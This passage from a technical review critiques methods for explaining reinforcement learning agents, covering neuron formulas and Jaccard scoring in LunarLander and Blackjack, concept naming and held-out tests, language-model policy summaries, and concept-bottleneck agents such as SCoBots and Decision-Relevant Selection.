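4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with these 10, up to a length of five atomic concepts, and return the best formula from any round.

With LunarLander's 26 atomic concepts, each round after the first scores 10 × 26 × 2 + 10 = 530 formulas. In the published pseudocode, "not" applies only to a whole candidate. To build "A or B, and not C", the search would therefore have to keep "neither A nor B" as an intermediate candidate, but this is the negation of a good candidate and would probably drop out of the beam. A reimplementation could avoid this problem by allowing negated atomic concepts in step 2.

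A beam search can miss the best formula even then, because it discards candidates that would become good only after another term is added. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds the best formula and compared it with a beam search of width 5 on three image classifiers. Where concepts overlapped, the beam search returned a different formula for 9, 23 and 39 percent of the neurons. The scores were only slightly worse (0.073 on average instead of 0.077 in one network), but the formulas often contained different concepts.

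LunarLander's concepts overlap in every state, but an exhaustive search is feasible. If each concept appears at most once and joins the formula with "and", "or" or "and not", there are about 650 million formulas with up to five terms, and an ordinary computer can check them all against 10,000 states.

### Three neurons in LunarLander

The network has three layers of 64 neurons. Jiang and colleagues present three neurons from the last one, whose formulas read as follows with the thresholds filled in:

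| Neuron | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | left leg on the ground and right leg on the ground | 0.984 |
| 41 | ((ω ≤ 0 or −0.34 < vx ≤ 0.48) and not right leg on the ground) or vx > 0.48 or y > 1.37 | 0.999 |
| 9 | (left leg on the ground or x ≤ −0.02) and not y > 1.37 | 0.840 |

Neuron 19 is the most convincing example. Its formula is short. Its activation is about 7.9 when both legs touch the ground and drops to zero as soon as the craft lifts off.

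Neuron 41 has the highest score, and Jiang and colleagues interpret it as a detector of "high-energy" states, in which the craft is high up or moving fast. The thresholds suggest a simpler interpretation that they don't discuss, which is that the formula is close to "right leg not on the ground". When the right leg is off the ground, the formula is false only if the craft is at once moving left faster than 0.34, turning in the positive direction, and no higher than 1.37. When the right leg is on the ground, the craft can't be very high, so the formula is true only if the craft is sliding quickly to the right. The formula is true even of a craft hovering motionless just above the pad, which has hardly any energy.

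The single term might score nearly as well as the whole formula. Suppose the right leg is off the ground in 800 of 1,000 states, 20 of these are the exceptions just described, and the neuron matches its formula perfectly. The neuron is then active in 780 states, and "right leg not on the ground" scores 780/800 = 0.975. Jiang and colleagues report neither this score nor how common the exceptions are, so the term and the formula still need to be compared on the recorded states.

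Their text also describes the last term, Y₄, as a height above 0.91, but their table of thresholds gives 1.37. Heights range from 0 to about 1.5 and flights start at the top, so a threshold of 0.91 would cover a good part of the descent, while 1.37 covers only its first moments. The description of neuron 9 has the same error.

The formula for neuron 9 covers more than the lower-left region that the neuron supposedly monitors. The cut at −0.02 is just left of the pad's centre, so its term includes every position further left, and the term for the left leg applies on both sides of the pad. The condition "and not y > 1.37" makes no difference to the left-leg term and can't be tested there, because a craft with its left leg on the ground is never above 1.37. La Rosa and Gilpin found the same problem in an image classifier, where a formula described a neuron as responding to ball pits outside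 dining rooms, although no image showed a ball pit in a dining room. A clearer formula for neuron 9 would be "left leg on the ground, or left of the centre and not near the top", which has the same score.

### Five neurons in Blackjack

For Blackjack, Jiang and colleagues also report the weights that connect each neuron to the two action values. A neuron's contribution to each action's estimated value is its activation times the corresponding weight. At an activation of 2, for example, neuron 13 lowers the estimate for sticking by 1.62 and the estimate for hitting by 0.70. The choice of action depends on the difference between the weights, shown in the last column.

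| Neuron | Formula | Score | Weight for sticking | Weight for hitting | Difference favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | player's sum is 17, 18, 19, 20 or 21 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.16 | sticking, by 0.21 |
| 13 | player's sum is 6, 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.79 | −0.81 | −0.35 | hitting, by 0.46 |
| 17 | dealer shows 7, 8, 9 or 10 | 0.89 | −0.20 | −0.08 | hitting, by 0.12 |
| 6 | player's sum is not 9, 10 or 11 | 0.89 | 0.08 | −0.19 | sticking, by 0.27 |
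| 60 | (no usable ace and sum is 20, or sum is 21) and dealer shows 10 | 0.60 | −0.148 | −0.268 | sticking, by 0.12 |

Most of this agrees with good play, which is to stick on high sums and hit more readily when the dealer shows a strong card. An ace is also a strong dealer card, but neuron 17's formula omits it despite having room for a fifth term. The state represents an ace as 1, so a neuron that responds to large numbers would miss it.

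The formula for neuron 13 is at the maximum length. It omits sums of 4 and 5, where hitting is just as safe, although Jiang and colleagues later label the neuron "at most 10". Because each sum is a separate concept, a range uses several terms. Adding concepts such as "sum is at most 10" to the initial list would make these formulas shorter and probably more accurate.

The paper gives neuron 60's formula without brackets. Those in the table follow the order of the search, which adds one atomic concept at a time. The neuron lowers the estimate for hitting more than the estimate for sticking, which fits the fact that hitting on 20 or 21 is usually a mistake. Jiang and colleagues suggest that it lowers both estimates because the situation is almost lost, but this fits the weights less well, and 20 and 21 are the two best sums a player can have. The formula's score is only 0.60, so it leaves much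 of the neuron's activity unexplained.

### Formulas that are true almost everywhere

Jaccard similarity has a serious weakness for neurons that are active most of the time. If a neuron is active in 95 percent of states, a formula that is always true scores 0.95. The search can easily produce such a formula, for example by joining all four intervals of height with "or". Jiang and colleagues exclude neurons that are active in under 5 percent of states, but they state no upper limit.

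Neurons 6 and 17 in Blackjack show how much this can matter, although Jiang and colleagues don't make this comparison. Both score 0.89. All 13 card ranks are equally likely in the environment, so the player's first two cards add up to something other than 9, 10 or 11 in 148 of 169 cases, or 88 percent. Jaccard similarity can't exceed the smaller of two rates divided by the larger: how often the formula is true and how often the neuron is active. If later hands are similar, neuron 6 must therefore be active at least 0.89 × 88 = 78 percent of the time, and a formula that is always true would score at least 0.78. The dealer shows a card from 7 to 10 in 7 of 13 cases, or 54 percent, so neuron 17 can be active at most 54/0.89 = 60 percent of the time, and the always-true formula would score at most 0.60. The score of 0.89 is therefore good evidence for neuron 17's formula but much weaker evidence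 for neuron 6's.

Earlier work showed signs of this problem. One neuron in the language network that Mu and Andreas studied scored 0.586, higher than any of their other examples, but they labelled it "unclear". Its formula requires only that the first sentence contain a noun and that the second not contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody", which is true of most sentence pairs.

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) provide more systematic evidence in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They divided each neuron's activations into five ranges and searched for a formula to describe each range. Formulas for the lowest range scored best, averaging 0.27 compared with 0.09 for the highest range, but they were the least informative. Of these formulas, 93 percent were broad ones such as "black or blue or grey", which the search also returned for untrained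 networks.

These results are also a reason not to set the threshold at 0, which ignores how strong an activation is. La Rosa and colleagues found that in ReLU networks, weak activations tend to correspond to general concepts and strong ones to specific concepts. Mu and Andreas counted only the top 0.5 percent of activations in their image classifier, so an always-true formula would score 0.005. Their average of 0.099 for formulas with up to ten terms therefore can't be compared with the LunarLander scores.

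Base rates could also affect Jiang and colleagues' finding that the average score falls steadily as the network's layers become wider. All the networks solved the task. Jiang and colleagues explain the decline by saying that wider networks spread what they have learned over more neurons, so each neuron matches a concept less well. This is plausible, but the score would also fall if neurons in wider networks were active less often. Reporting the average activity rate for each width would help distinguish these explanations. Jiang and colleagues chose the 64-neuron network because its neurons matched concepts well, so their examples come from favourable conditions, whereas someone who has to explain an existing agent can't choose its width.

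### Better ways to judge a formula

The simplest remedy is to report two baselines next to each score, the neuron's activity rate (which an always-true formula would score) and the score of the best one-term formula. If "right leg not on the ground" scores 0.975 for neuron 41, readers can decide whether four more terms are worth the extra 0.024. Longer formulas tend to score better anyway. In the image classifier of Mu and Andreas, the average score rose from 0.059 with one term to 0.099 with up to ten.

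A score can also include the correction. Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues (2019), in *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data*, worked out the similarity to expect by chance when they studied which species occur in the same places. If a neuron is active in a share p of states and an unrelated formula is true in a share q, the expected score is

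E = pq / (p + q − pq)

The centred score is J minus E. In the first example, J is 0.69. With 1,000 states, p is 0.10, q is 0.12 and E is 0.06, so the match is far better than chance. With only 130 states, E is 0.72, so the formula matches worse than an unrelated one would. Jaccard similarity is the same in both cases because it doesn't count the states where the neuron is inactive and the formula is false.

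An always-true formula has q = 1 and E = p, so its centred score is 0. However, a perfect formula for a neuron that is active 95 percent of the time has a centred score of only 0.095. Dividing the centred score by 1 − E solves this, since a perfect formula then always scores 1.

Another option is correlation, which can use the strength of the activations. If neurons 6 and 17 are active exactly as often as their formulas are true, a Jaccard similarity of 0.89 corresponds to a correlation of 0.53 for neuron 6 and 0.87 for neuron 17. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compared 18 ways of scoring explanations on neurons whose function was already known, such as the output neurons of a classifier. Correlation was best at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones, averaging 0.877 out of 1, compared with 0.814 for Jaccard similarity.

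Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score falls when they randomly remove half of a concept's positive labels or add enough to double them. Jaccard similarity passed both tests, while accuracy and several other common scores failed. But doubling is impossible for a concept that is true in more than half of the inputs, so the second test doesn't cover the neurons for which Jaccard similarity is most misleading.

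None of these scores corrects for the fact that the best of thousands of formulas will fit the sample somewhat too well. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating an explanation on data that were not used to find it. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proposes repeating the search on many resampled datasets and counting how often each concept comes out as the best match. For an agent, the resampling should use whole flights or games, as with the thresholds. Running the search on an untrained network of the same size would give another baseline, since a neuron with random weights may also match some formula about leg contact or height fairly well.

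## Giving induced concepts names

An induced concept is an interval, a cluster of states or a direction in a network's activations. Naming it adds the claim that a person who reads the name will think of the same states. This claim can be false even when the concept is exactly right. Scores such as Jaccard similarity can't detect the error because they compare a neuron with an interval, not with the interval's name.

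The safest name for an interval is its thresholds. Nobody can dispute "vertical velocity between −0.48 and 0.07", but few readers will know how fast a craft is falling at −0.48, or whether that is dangerous. Clusters and directions usually can't be named this way because they don't set limits on named variables. People therefore interpret these concepts themselves, fill in sentence templates, ask a language model, or show typical states instead of using words.

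### A falling craft that counts as "stable hovering"

In LunarLander, Jiang and colleagues used the value function to split vertical velocity into four intervals, at −0.66, −0.48 and 0.07, then named the intervals by inspecting them. The table adds the speeds after correcting for units and a more accurate name for each interval.

| Vertical velocity | Speed in units per second | Name from Jiang and colleagues | Closer name |
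|---|---|---|---|
| up to −0.66 | falling at 4.95 or more | fast descent | very fast fall |
| −0.66 to −0.48 | falling at 3.6 to 4.95 | slow descent | fast fall |
| −0.48 to 0.07 | between falling at 3.6 and rising at 0.5 | stable hovering | slow fall or constant height |
| above 0.07 | rising at more than 0.5 | ascent | rise |

The concept "stable hovering" includes a craft with a vertical velocity of −0.4, which is falling at 3 units per second. Flights start at a height of about 1.5, or 10 units, and a craft falling at that speed would cover the whole distance in 3.3 seconds. "Stable" is also wrong, because the interval doesn't limit tilt, rotation or sideways speed. The interval also includes a craft that has landed, since its vertical velocity is 0.

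The mistake may come from an overlooked threshold. In the text, Jiang and colleagues mention only the cuts at −0.48 and 0.07, which make three intervals, but they list four names. The names would fit if the remaining cut were just below 0, separating a slow descent from hovering, but the table puts it at −0.66.

The easiest fix is to rename the intervals, which leaves the concepts and every formula built from them unchanged. Adding a cut at −0.07 would create a real hovering interval, but its threshold would come from a person rather than the agent. It would also obscure the finding that the procedure had three cuts to place and used none of them to separate hovering from a gentle fall. To check whether the agent's value estimate differs between the two, one can calculate how much the extra cut would reduce the variance within the interval. If a tenth of the states in the interval lie above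 −0.07 and their average value is 5 points higher than the rest, the reduction is only 0.1 × 0.9 × 5² = 2.25.

The third option, reporting only the numbers, is exact but hard to read, especially in the environment's inconsistent units. It seems best to rename the interval and print the corrected thresholds next to the name the first time it appears. If the explanation needs a concept of hovering, a new cut is justified as long as readers are told that a person chose it.

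None of the three complete formulas that Jiang and colleagues give for LunarLander neurons uses vertical velocity, so this misnomer has little effect on them. But neuron 9's formula contains another misnomer. They call positions below −0.02 the "far-left region", although these include nearly everything left of the pad's centre.

### Filling in templates

Templates make naming consistent, because the same interval always gets the same word. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, present a system that uses them to answer questions such as "when will you take this action?" It needs a record of the agent's states and actions, and works as follows:

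1. A language model translates the question into a database query, which selects the relevant states.
2. Thresholds turn each number into a level, such as "low" or "high". An expert can set them, or a small decision tree can find the thresholds that best predict the action from that variable alone.
3. A clustering algorithm groups states with similar levels.
4. In each cluster, the system keeps the most frequent combinations of levels until they cover a chosen share of the states. The description includes only the levels that all these combinations have in common.
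5. A template turns each description into text and joins them with "or".

Suppose a cluster contains 100 states in which a lander fires its main engine. In 50 of them, height is low, falling speed is high and tilt is low. Another 30 are the same except that tilt is high, and the remaining 20 are a mixture. If the chosen share is 70 percent, the system keeps the first two combinations and drops the mixture. Tilt differs between the two, so the text leaves it out and reads "height is low and falling speed is high".

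The language model only interprets the question and never describes the agent. Terra and colleagues also asked three language models to write the text from the selected data, but the models left out some of the data and made mistakes presenting the rest.

To score the texts, Terra and colleagues turn them back into rules. Each description becomes a condition for its action, weighted by how often the agent takes that action when the condition holds. The predicted action is the one with the highest total weight, and they treat a state that fits no description like the nearest one that does. In LunarLander, the predictions matched the agent's recorded actions in 49.0 percent of states when the thresholds came from decision trees, and in 33.8 percent when they were medians. Across LunarLander, two other small environments and a simulation of mobile network antennas, average accuracy rose from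 74.7 percent with two levels per variable to 80.2 percent with five.

They also used the rules to control the environments. The rules sometimes got the car up the hill in Mountain Car, but they did badly in LunarLander, where a few wrong actions at critical moments can ruin a flight.

This is a good way to check a text, but it tests only the thresholds, not the words. The conversion into rules uses the same thresholds that produced the text, so swapping "high" and "low" throughout would not change the scores.

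In an example from the antenna simulation, Terra and colleagues imagine an expert who calls a signal-to-noise ratio "high" above 13 decibels, while a threshold of 10 would separate the agent's actions better. With the lower threshold, a ratio of 11 would count as "high", although the simulation's reward treats only ratios above 13 as good. An engineer who read that the agent acts "when the ratio is high" would misunderstand the agent. Two of Terra and colleagues' techniques make such misunderstandings more likely because they move thresholds to improve the explanations but keep the same words. Writing "high (above 10 decibels)" would prevent these misunderstandings.

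*CODEX* (Mathes, Inman and colleagues, 2023), an older system, clusters sentences instead of states. It uses templates to describe each step of a game in sentences such as "The door is open." A small language model converts the sentences into vectors, a clustering algorithm groups them, and typical sentences from each cluster form the summary. In one episode, this reduced 145 sentences to 11. The summary can't include invented events, because it only repeats existing sentences. Mathes and colleagues measured how compact and well separated the clusters were, but didn't test whether the summaries helped people understand the agent.

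### Asking a language model to describe the agent

A language model can also write the whole description. In *SySLLM*, Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025) recorded 50 episodes of an agent in a small grid world and used fixed rules to put each observation and action into words. They then asked GPT-4 Turbo to summarize the agent's policy. Because the wording varies between attempts, they generated ten summaries, converted them into vectors, and chose the fifth closest to the average. Summaries nearer the average tended to be too general, and those further away too specific.

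They did this for seven agents in five environments. Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning then watched two-minute videos of six of the agents and wrote their own summaries. With partial matches counting half, the model's summaries covered 81 percent of the students' points, and the students confirmed 82 percent of the model's points. One agent can move, turn and handle objects but has no action for checking anything, and all the students who judged it rejected the statement that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

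Admoni and colleagues also compared the texts with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that selects video clips of moments when a wrong action would do the most harm, in a study with 192 participants. The participants clearly preferred the texts, and 75.5 percent found them better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. In a second task, they had to choose which of three videos showed the agent that matched a summary. The texts did not significantly improve their results for any of the three agents tested. For one agent, which sees only a 3 × 3 area, people with the text were significantly more confident but not significantly more often right.

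The one summary that Admoni and colleagues print in full contains two errors that they don't discuss. It refers to 70 episodes, but they recorded 50, and the 70 in their prompt is the maximum length of an episode. The model also wrote that the agent has "a limited perception range" and recommended a wider field of vision, but this agent can see every square in front of it. In the prompt, they had asked the model to work out the field of vision and warned that the agent might see only part of the grid, which probably suggested the answer.

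These summaries are harder to check than a misnamed interval because they aren't based on defined concepts. If an interval is wrongly named "stable hovering", anyone can look up its thresholds and see the mistake, but to check "turns towards the nearest key", someone first has to decide which states and movements count.

A language model's success at naming may also depend on how familiar the environment is. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a test that replaced the names of observations with meaningless codes and had a language model infer their meaning from recorded steps. In Unlock, a grid world where the agent needs a key to open a door, the model identified the task in every run and usually worked out the codes for the key and the door. In another environment, it never identified the task, and even with the real names, it concluded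 in one run that the task was a card-matching game. Unlock is a standard test environment, so the model may have recognized it from its training data.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which names more than 33,000 concepts found in text, warns that a language model can give a fluent name to a pattern that people wouldn't recognize. A second model that sees the same evidence may then approve the name, so its approval is not a sufficient check. As a safeguard, the paper proposes comparing the model's names with names that people wrote independently.

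### Showing states instead of words

A concept can be labelled with a typical state instead of words. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, select one such state, called a prototype, for each action. They train a small network on the agent's activations to place states with the same action close together and states with different actions far apart, while preserving which states are neighbours. The network also learns a central point for each action, and the recorded state nearest to this point becomes the prototype. A new policy then chooses its actions by comparing the current state with the prototypes.

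In a study with a car-racing game, 25 people saw the prototypes and another 25 received no explanation. Both groups predicted whether the car would drive safely in 20 situations. Their ratings were similar on the normal track, but on altered tracks where the agent failed, the people with prototypes were more likely to expect unsafe driving. Hand-picked prototypes received similar ratings for acceleration and slightly better ones for the other actions. The study shows that prototypes are better than no explanation, but no group received a description in words, so it doesn't show that prototypes are better than names.

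A prototype leaves people guessing which feature matters. A picture of a car in a bend could stand for the bend, the car's speed or its distance from the grass. Still pictures also can't show velocity, so a hovering lander looks the same as one falling at 3 units per second. Short clips would solve this, preferably several for each concept, some from just inside its thresholds and some from just outside. A clip of a craft at −0.45 would have shown immediately that "stable hovering" was the wrong name.

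### Testing a name on held-out states

The most direct test of a name is to see whether someone who knows only the name picks out the right states:

1. Set aside whole episodes that played no part in forming or naming the concept.
2. Take states from these episodes, both inside and outside the concept, including some near its boundary.
3. Give a second person or model the name alone, without thresholds or examples, and have them decide for each state whether the name applies.
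4. Compare their answers with the concept.

The share of states on which they agree is a poor measure, because some agreement arises by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose 90 of a lander's 200 held-out states lie in the interval from −0.48 to 0.07. A second person, given the name "stable hovering", selects 20 states, 18 of them in the interval. The person's selection matches the concept on these 18 states and on the 108 that neither includes, so agreement is 126 of 200, or 63 percent. The concept holds in 45 percent of states and the person selects 10 percent, so chance agreement is 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.90 = 54 percent. Kappa is therefore (0.63 − 0.54) / 0.46 = 0.20. The table compares this result with invented results for two other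 names.

| Name | States selected | Of these, in the interval | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stable hovering | 20 | 18 | 63% | 0.20 |
| slow fall or constant height | 100 | 80 | 85% | 0.70 |
| in flight | 185 | 75 | 37.5% | −0.15 |

The counts also show that "stable hovering" is too narrow and "in flight" is too broad. Nearly all the states that "stable hovering" selects are in the interval, but it leaves out most of the interval.

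It helps to have at least two people sort the states. If they agree closely with each other but not with the concept, the name is clear but wrong. If they also disagree with each other, the name is too vague. A language model can sort many more states than a person can, but it should not be the model that invented the name. People should sort a sample of the same states to check the model's sorting.

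In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) automate a similar test for features from sparse autoencoders. Before examining any activations, they fix a list of possible names, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature can get a name only if its precision and recall for the named fact both reach a set minimum. If several names qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall. The name must then meet the same requirements in held-out episodes, and no single episode may supply too much of the evidence.

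This rule prevents someone from inventing a name to suit a few striking examples. But it compares features with recorded facts, not with what readers understand by the name. If the recordings define "near the bowl" as within 10 centimetres and readers take it to mean within 2, the name will pass and still mislead them.

### Useless names and borrowed purposes

Some names pass the held-out test but are still useless. "Vertical velocity between −0.48 and 0.07" would score a kappa of 1 with anyone who can read the state variables, but it doesn't help a person who doesn't know what those speeds mean for a landing. If a concept came from grouping states by action, "the agent fires its main engine here" would also score very well, but it would be a circular explanation.

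Other names are true of a concept's members but too general to be informative. *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025) gives examples of labels from a language model that were too vague to keep. For an agent, "in flight" is such a label, and the test will show this only if it includes enough states from outside the concept. A stricter version of the test gives the second person all the names for a variable and asks them to assign each state to one. The names then have to distinguish neighbouring intervals, such as a slow fall and a fast one.

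Names that attribute a purpose are harder to test. Jiang and colleagues found a neuron whose formula depends mainly on whether the craft is to the right of 0.23, and they describe it as encoding a "correction from right" manoeuvre. The concept is only a position, but "correction" implies that the agent is trying to return to the pad. Since the pad is always at (0, 0), an agent that steers towards the pad behaves the same as one that steers towards the coordinate 0. The name "right of the pad" would describe the concept without implying either goal.

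The held-out test can't show that a name gives the wrong purpose if the supposed goal and the real cue always occur together. The Ninja agent that seemed to head for the mushroom may have been responding to the wall beside it. If people sorted ordinary frames by "heading for the mushroom", their sorting would probably still match the cluster. The test needs some frames with the mushroom but no wall, and some with the wall but no mushroom.

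A purpose attributed to the agent can also come straight from the prompt. Admoni and colleagues told the language model that the goal was to open the door, so the model was repeating the prompt when it stated that this was the agent's primary goal. Readers may then add their own interpretations. One participant concluded from a summary that the agent was using code for a maze strategy, always turning right at a wall, although the agent was a trained neural network. "Usually turns right at walls" would have described the same behaviour, and anyone could check it by counting turns.

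## Concept sets built by people, and automatic selection from them

Induced concepts are found first and named afterwards, which is how a falling craft came to be labelled "stable hovering". In many concept-based agents, by contrast, an expert first decides which concepts matter and names them, and the agent then learns to recognize and use them.

Building a set of concepts involves four jobs:

- defining each concept, for example by fixing the angle at which a craft counts as tilted
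- labelling states, which means deciding for each state whether the concept holds
- choosing which concepts an agent or an explanation will use
- naming the concepts

The difficulty of each job depends on the environment. In LunarLander, labelling is trivial once the concept is defined, because a program can compare the angle with the limit. With camera images, the definition can stay the same, but a person or a trained network has to judge the angle in every image. A system that automates one of these jobs may leave the other three to people.

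### Policies trained on an expert's concepts

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained concept-based policies for robots that play tag. One team tries to reach a goal, and the other defends it by tagging the attackers. The defenders' network first predicts five concepts: whether an opponent is within tagging range, which of three strategies the attackers are following, which opponent to pursue, and the relative orientation and position of each opponent. The last two are numeric. The training loss adds a penalty for wrong concept values to the usual reinforcement learning loss, so it needs the correct values in every state, which a hand-written function supplied.

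With two robots on each side, defenders that acted on the five concepts alone won 83 percent of simulated games, compared with 19 percent for an ordinary network. The ordinary network was at a disadvantage because Zabounidis and colleagues had designed the concepts to contain enough information for the task. When they trained policies on only some of the concepts, those given orientation and position won 80 percent of games, and those given the other three won 23 percent. Adding strategy and target to orientation and position did little to raise the win rate, although strategy and target would sound best in an explanation.

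On real robots, the policy with all five concepts won only 25 percent of games, because many of its concept predictions were now wrong. When a program overwrote the predictions with the correct values at every step, the policy won 95 percent. The effect is large, but each policy played only 20 games, and no person could enter corrections that quickly. Another policy predicted only range, strategy and target, and had an extra channel for other information. It won 10 percent of games without corrections and none with them, probably because the program couldn't correct the errors in the extra channel.

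### Fewer labels

A function that supplies correct concept values is often unavailable, and an agent may meet millions of states during training. Ye, Milani and colleagues (2024), in *LICORICE*, reduced the number of labels by choosing carefully which states to label:

1. Run the current policy and keep each state with a certain probability, so that the sample isn't full of nearly identical neighbours.
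2. Train several concept predictors on the labels collected so far, and find the states on which they disagree most.
3. Request labels for those states and continue training the main concept predictor.
4. Freeze that predictor and train the part of the policy that chooses actions. Then return to step 1, because a better policy reaches new kinds of states.

For concepts with discrete values, disagreement is 1 minus the share of predictors that make the most common prediction. If three of five predictors predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, even if they are wrong.

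This method needed at most 500 labels in each of three small environments and at most 5,000 in each of two Atari games, without any loss of reward. GPT-4o, a language model that also accepts images, could replace the annotator in only some of the environments. The "human" labels in the main experiments came from the environments' source code or the games' memory, so these experiments don't show how human mistakes would affect the result. Each label covers every concept in a state, so 500 labels in DoorKey, which has 12 concepts, would require 6,000 separate answers.

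LICORICE automates most of the labelling, but people still have to define every concept. Disagreement between predictors can reveal states in which "door open" is hard to judge, but not that the list is missing a concept the agent needs.

### Relations between objects

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots, which decide in three stages. The first lists the objects in an Atari game and their properties, such as position, size and colour. The second uses a fixed set of functions to compute relations between these objects, such as distance, and other quantities, such as speed; most of the results are numbers. In the third, a small neural network learns to choose the action, and a decision tree then imitates the network. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning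 agents* (2024) explains that the tree is necessary because the rule for choosing the action must be readable, as well as the concepts.

People write the functions, but a program applies them to every suitable object or pair of objects, so nobody has to define "distance from my paddle to the ball" separately. In nine Atari games, SCoBots scored about as well as ordinary deep agents or better. Delfosse and colleagues took the objects from existing software that reads the game's memory, so these scores don't reflect the errors a pixel-based detector would make.

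Delfosse and colleagues' most important finding concerns Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The opponent's paddle constantly follows the ball, so an agent can place its paddle by watching the opponent instead of the ball. An ordinary agent scored highly, and maps of the important pixels suggested sensible reasons for its actions. But when they hid the opponent, the agent could no longer catch the ball. SCoBots can make this dependence visible because the distance to the opponent's paddle is one of their named relations. A user can remove this relation to make the agent rely on other information, such as the ball's position.

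### Explanations made from expert concepts

*State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) sets stricter requirements for a concept. It must come from human knowledge of the task, relate to the agent's goal, and apply to many situations. In chess, "king safety" would qualify, but "knight on A4" would not. By this standard, "low altitude" is hardly a concept either, since it doesn't indicate whether being low helps or harms the landing.

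Das and colleagues took eight concepts for LunarLander from the environment's reward function. Each concept describes what an action achieves in a state, such as moving the craft closer to the centre, reducing its tilt or saving fuel. They wrote rules that assign the concepts to steps of the game, then trained a network to match each step with a text such as "Fire left engine because it decreases tilt". The network found the right text almost every time in LunarLander and about 88 percent of the time in the board game Connect 4.

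In a study with 75 people, these texts improved participants' play in Connect 4. In LunarLander, with 105 people, participants improved significantly only when the system left out less urgent concepts and combined repeated steps into one sentence. Das and colleagues set the thresholds for urgency by inspecting an agent's behaviour. They give the example of a horizontal position above 0.15. This threshold lies between two that Jiang and colleagues induced, 0.12 and 0.23.

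The method does not fully justify the word "because" in these texts. The matching network receives the game's states but nothing from inside the agent. If firing the left engine reduces the tilt, the text gives this as the reason, even if the agent fired the engine because of its horizontal position. The study measured how well people played afterwards, but a text can help people play well even if it gets the agent's reasons wrong.

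### Who does which job

The table compares these systems with the selection method of Raman and colleagues and the induction method of Jiang and colleagues.

| System | Defining | Labelling | Choosing | Naming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept policy models, Zabounidis and colleagues | people | hand-written function in training, then a network | people | people |
| SCoBots, Delfosse and colleagues | people write functions, a program applies them | automatic, given the objects | people remove concepts | people |
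| State2Explanation, Das and colleagues | people | hand-written rules, then a network | people set thresholds | people |
| LICORICE, Ye and colleagues | people | mostly automatic | people | people |
| Decision-Relevant Selection, Raman and colleagues | people | hand-written rules or a network | automatic | people |
| Value-based intervals, Jiang and colleagues | automatic thresholds on named variables | automatic | automatic search for each neuron | people |

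People name the concepts in every row. Even the automatic definitions in the last row depend partly on people, because someone chose state variables such as angle and vertical velocity.

### Selecting concepts by the states they separate

Raman and colleagues published Decision-Relevant Selection, or DRS, in April 2026. DRS selects at most k concepts from a bank of K candidates, and a new policy then trains on them. The idea is that a concept is worth including if, without it, the policy would fail to distinguish states with different consequences.

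To measure how different two states are, DRS uses the Q-distance:

D(s, s′) = the largest value of |Q(s,a) − Q(s′,a)| over all actions a

Suppose two mirror-image states, each with two actions, have action values (10, 2) and (2, 10). Both states have a value V of 10, so splitting states by the value function can't separate them. Their Q-distance is 8, because each action's value differs by 8 between the two states.

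Q-distance also separates states that don't need separating. A third state with action values (18, 10) is 8 away from the first, although the same action is best in both by the same margin. Comparing advantages instead would avoid this. The first and third states both have advantages of (0, −8), so their distance would be 0, while the mirror-image states would still be 8 apart.

The abstraction error ε of a set of concepts is the largest Q-distance between any two states that have the same pattern of zeros and ones. It measures the worst confusion that the set permits. To select concepts, DRS considers pairs of sampled states and sets Y(s, s′) to 1 if it counts the pair as separated and to 0 otherwise. It then minimizes

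Σ D(s, s′) × (1 − Y(s, s′))

under four conditions:

- The set contains at most k concepts.
- A pair can count as separated only if at least one selected concept differs between its two states.
- A pair can count as separated only if every pair with a larger Q-distance does too.
- Of the pairs in which the original policy takes different actions, at least a share ρ must count as separated.

The third condition, the ordering constraint, makes the problem depend on the largest distance instead of the sum of the distances. If a set fails to separate the most distant pair, none of the other pairs it separates count.

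A second version, DRS-log, allows for mistakes in the predicted concepts. If a concept differs between two states and the predictor is right with probability δ in each, independently, the predictions differ with probability δ² + (1 − δ)². The second term covers the case where both predictions are wrong, so the predicted values still differ but are swapped. For δ = 0.85, the probability is 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 0.745. With two such concepts, the chance that at least one prediction differs rises to 1 − 0.255² = 0.935, so DRS-log can benefit from selecting several concepts that distinguish the same states.

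### How much the guarantees are worth

Raman and colleagues take a performance bound from the theory of state abstraction. If π\* is the best possible policy and π_c the best policy that uses only the selected concepts, then in every state

V(s) under π\* − V(s) under π_c ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

With an abstraction error ε of 0.1 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, the right-hand side is 0.2 / 0.0001 = 2,000. But if the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound is twenty times the largest possible loss. With these rewards, the bound is below that maximum only if ε is below (1 − γ)/2, which is 0.005 here. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would require an ε of 0.0005 or less. Raman and colleagues point out that the squared term is standard for approximate abstractions and hard to improve.

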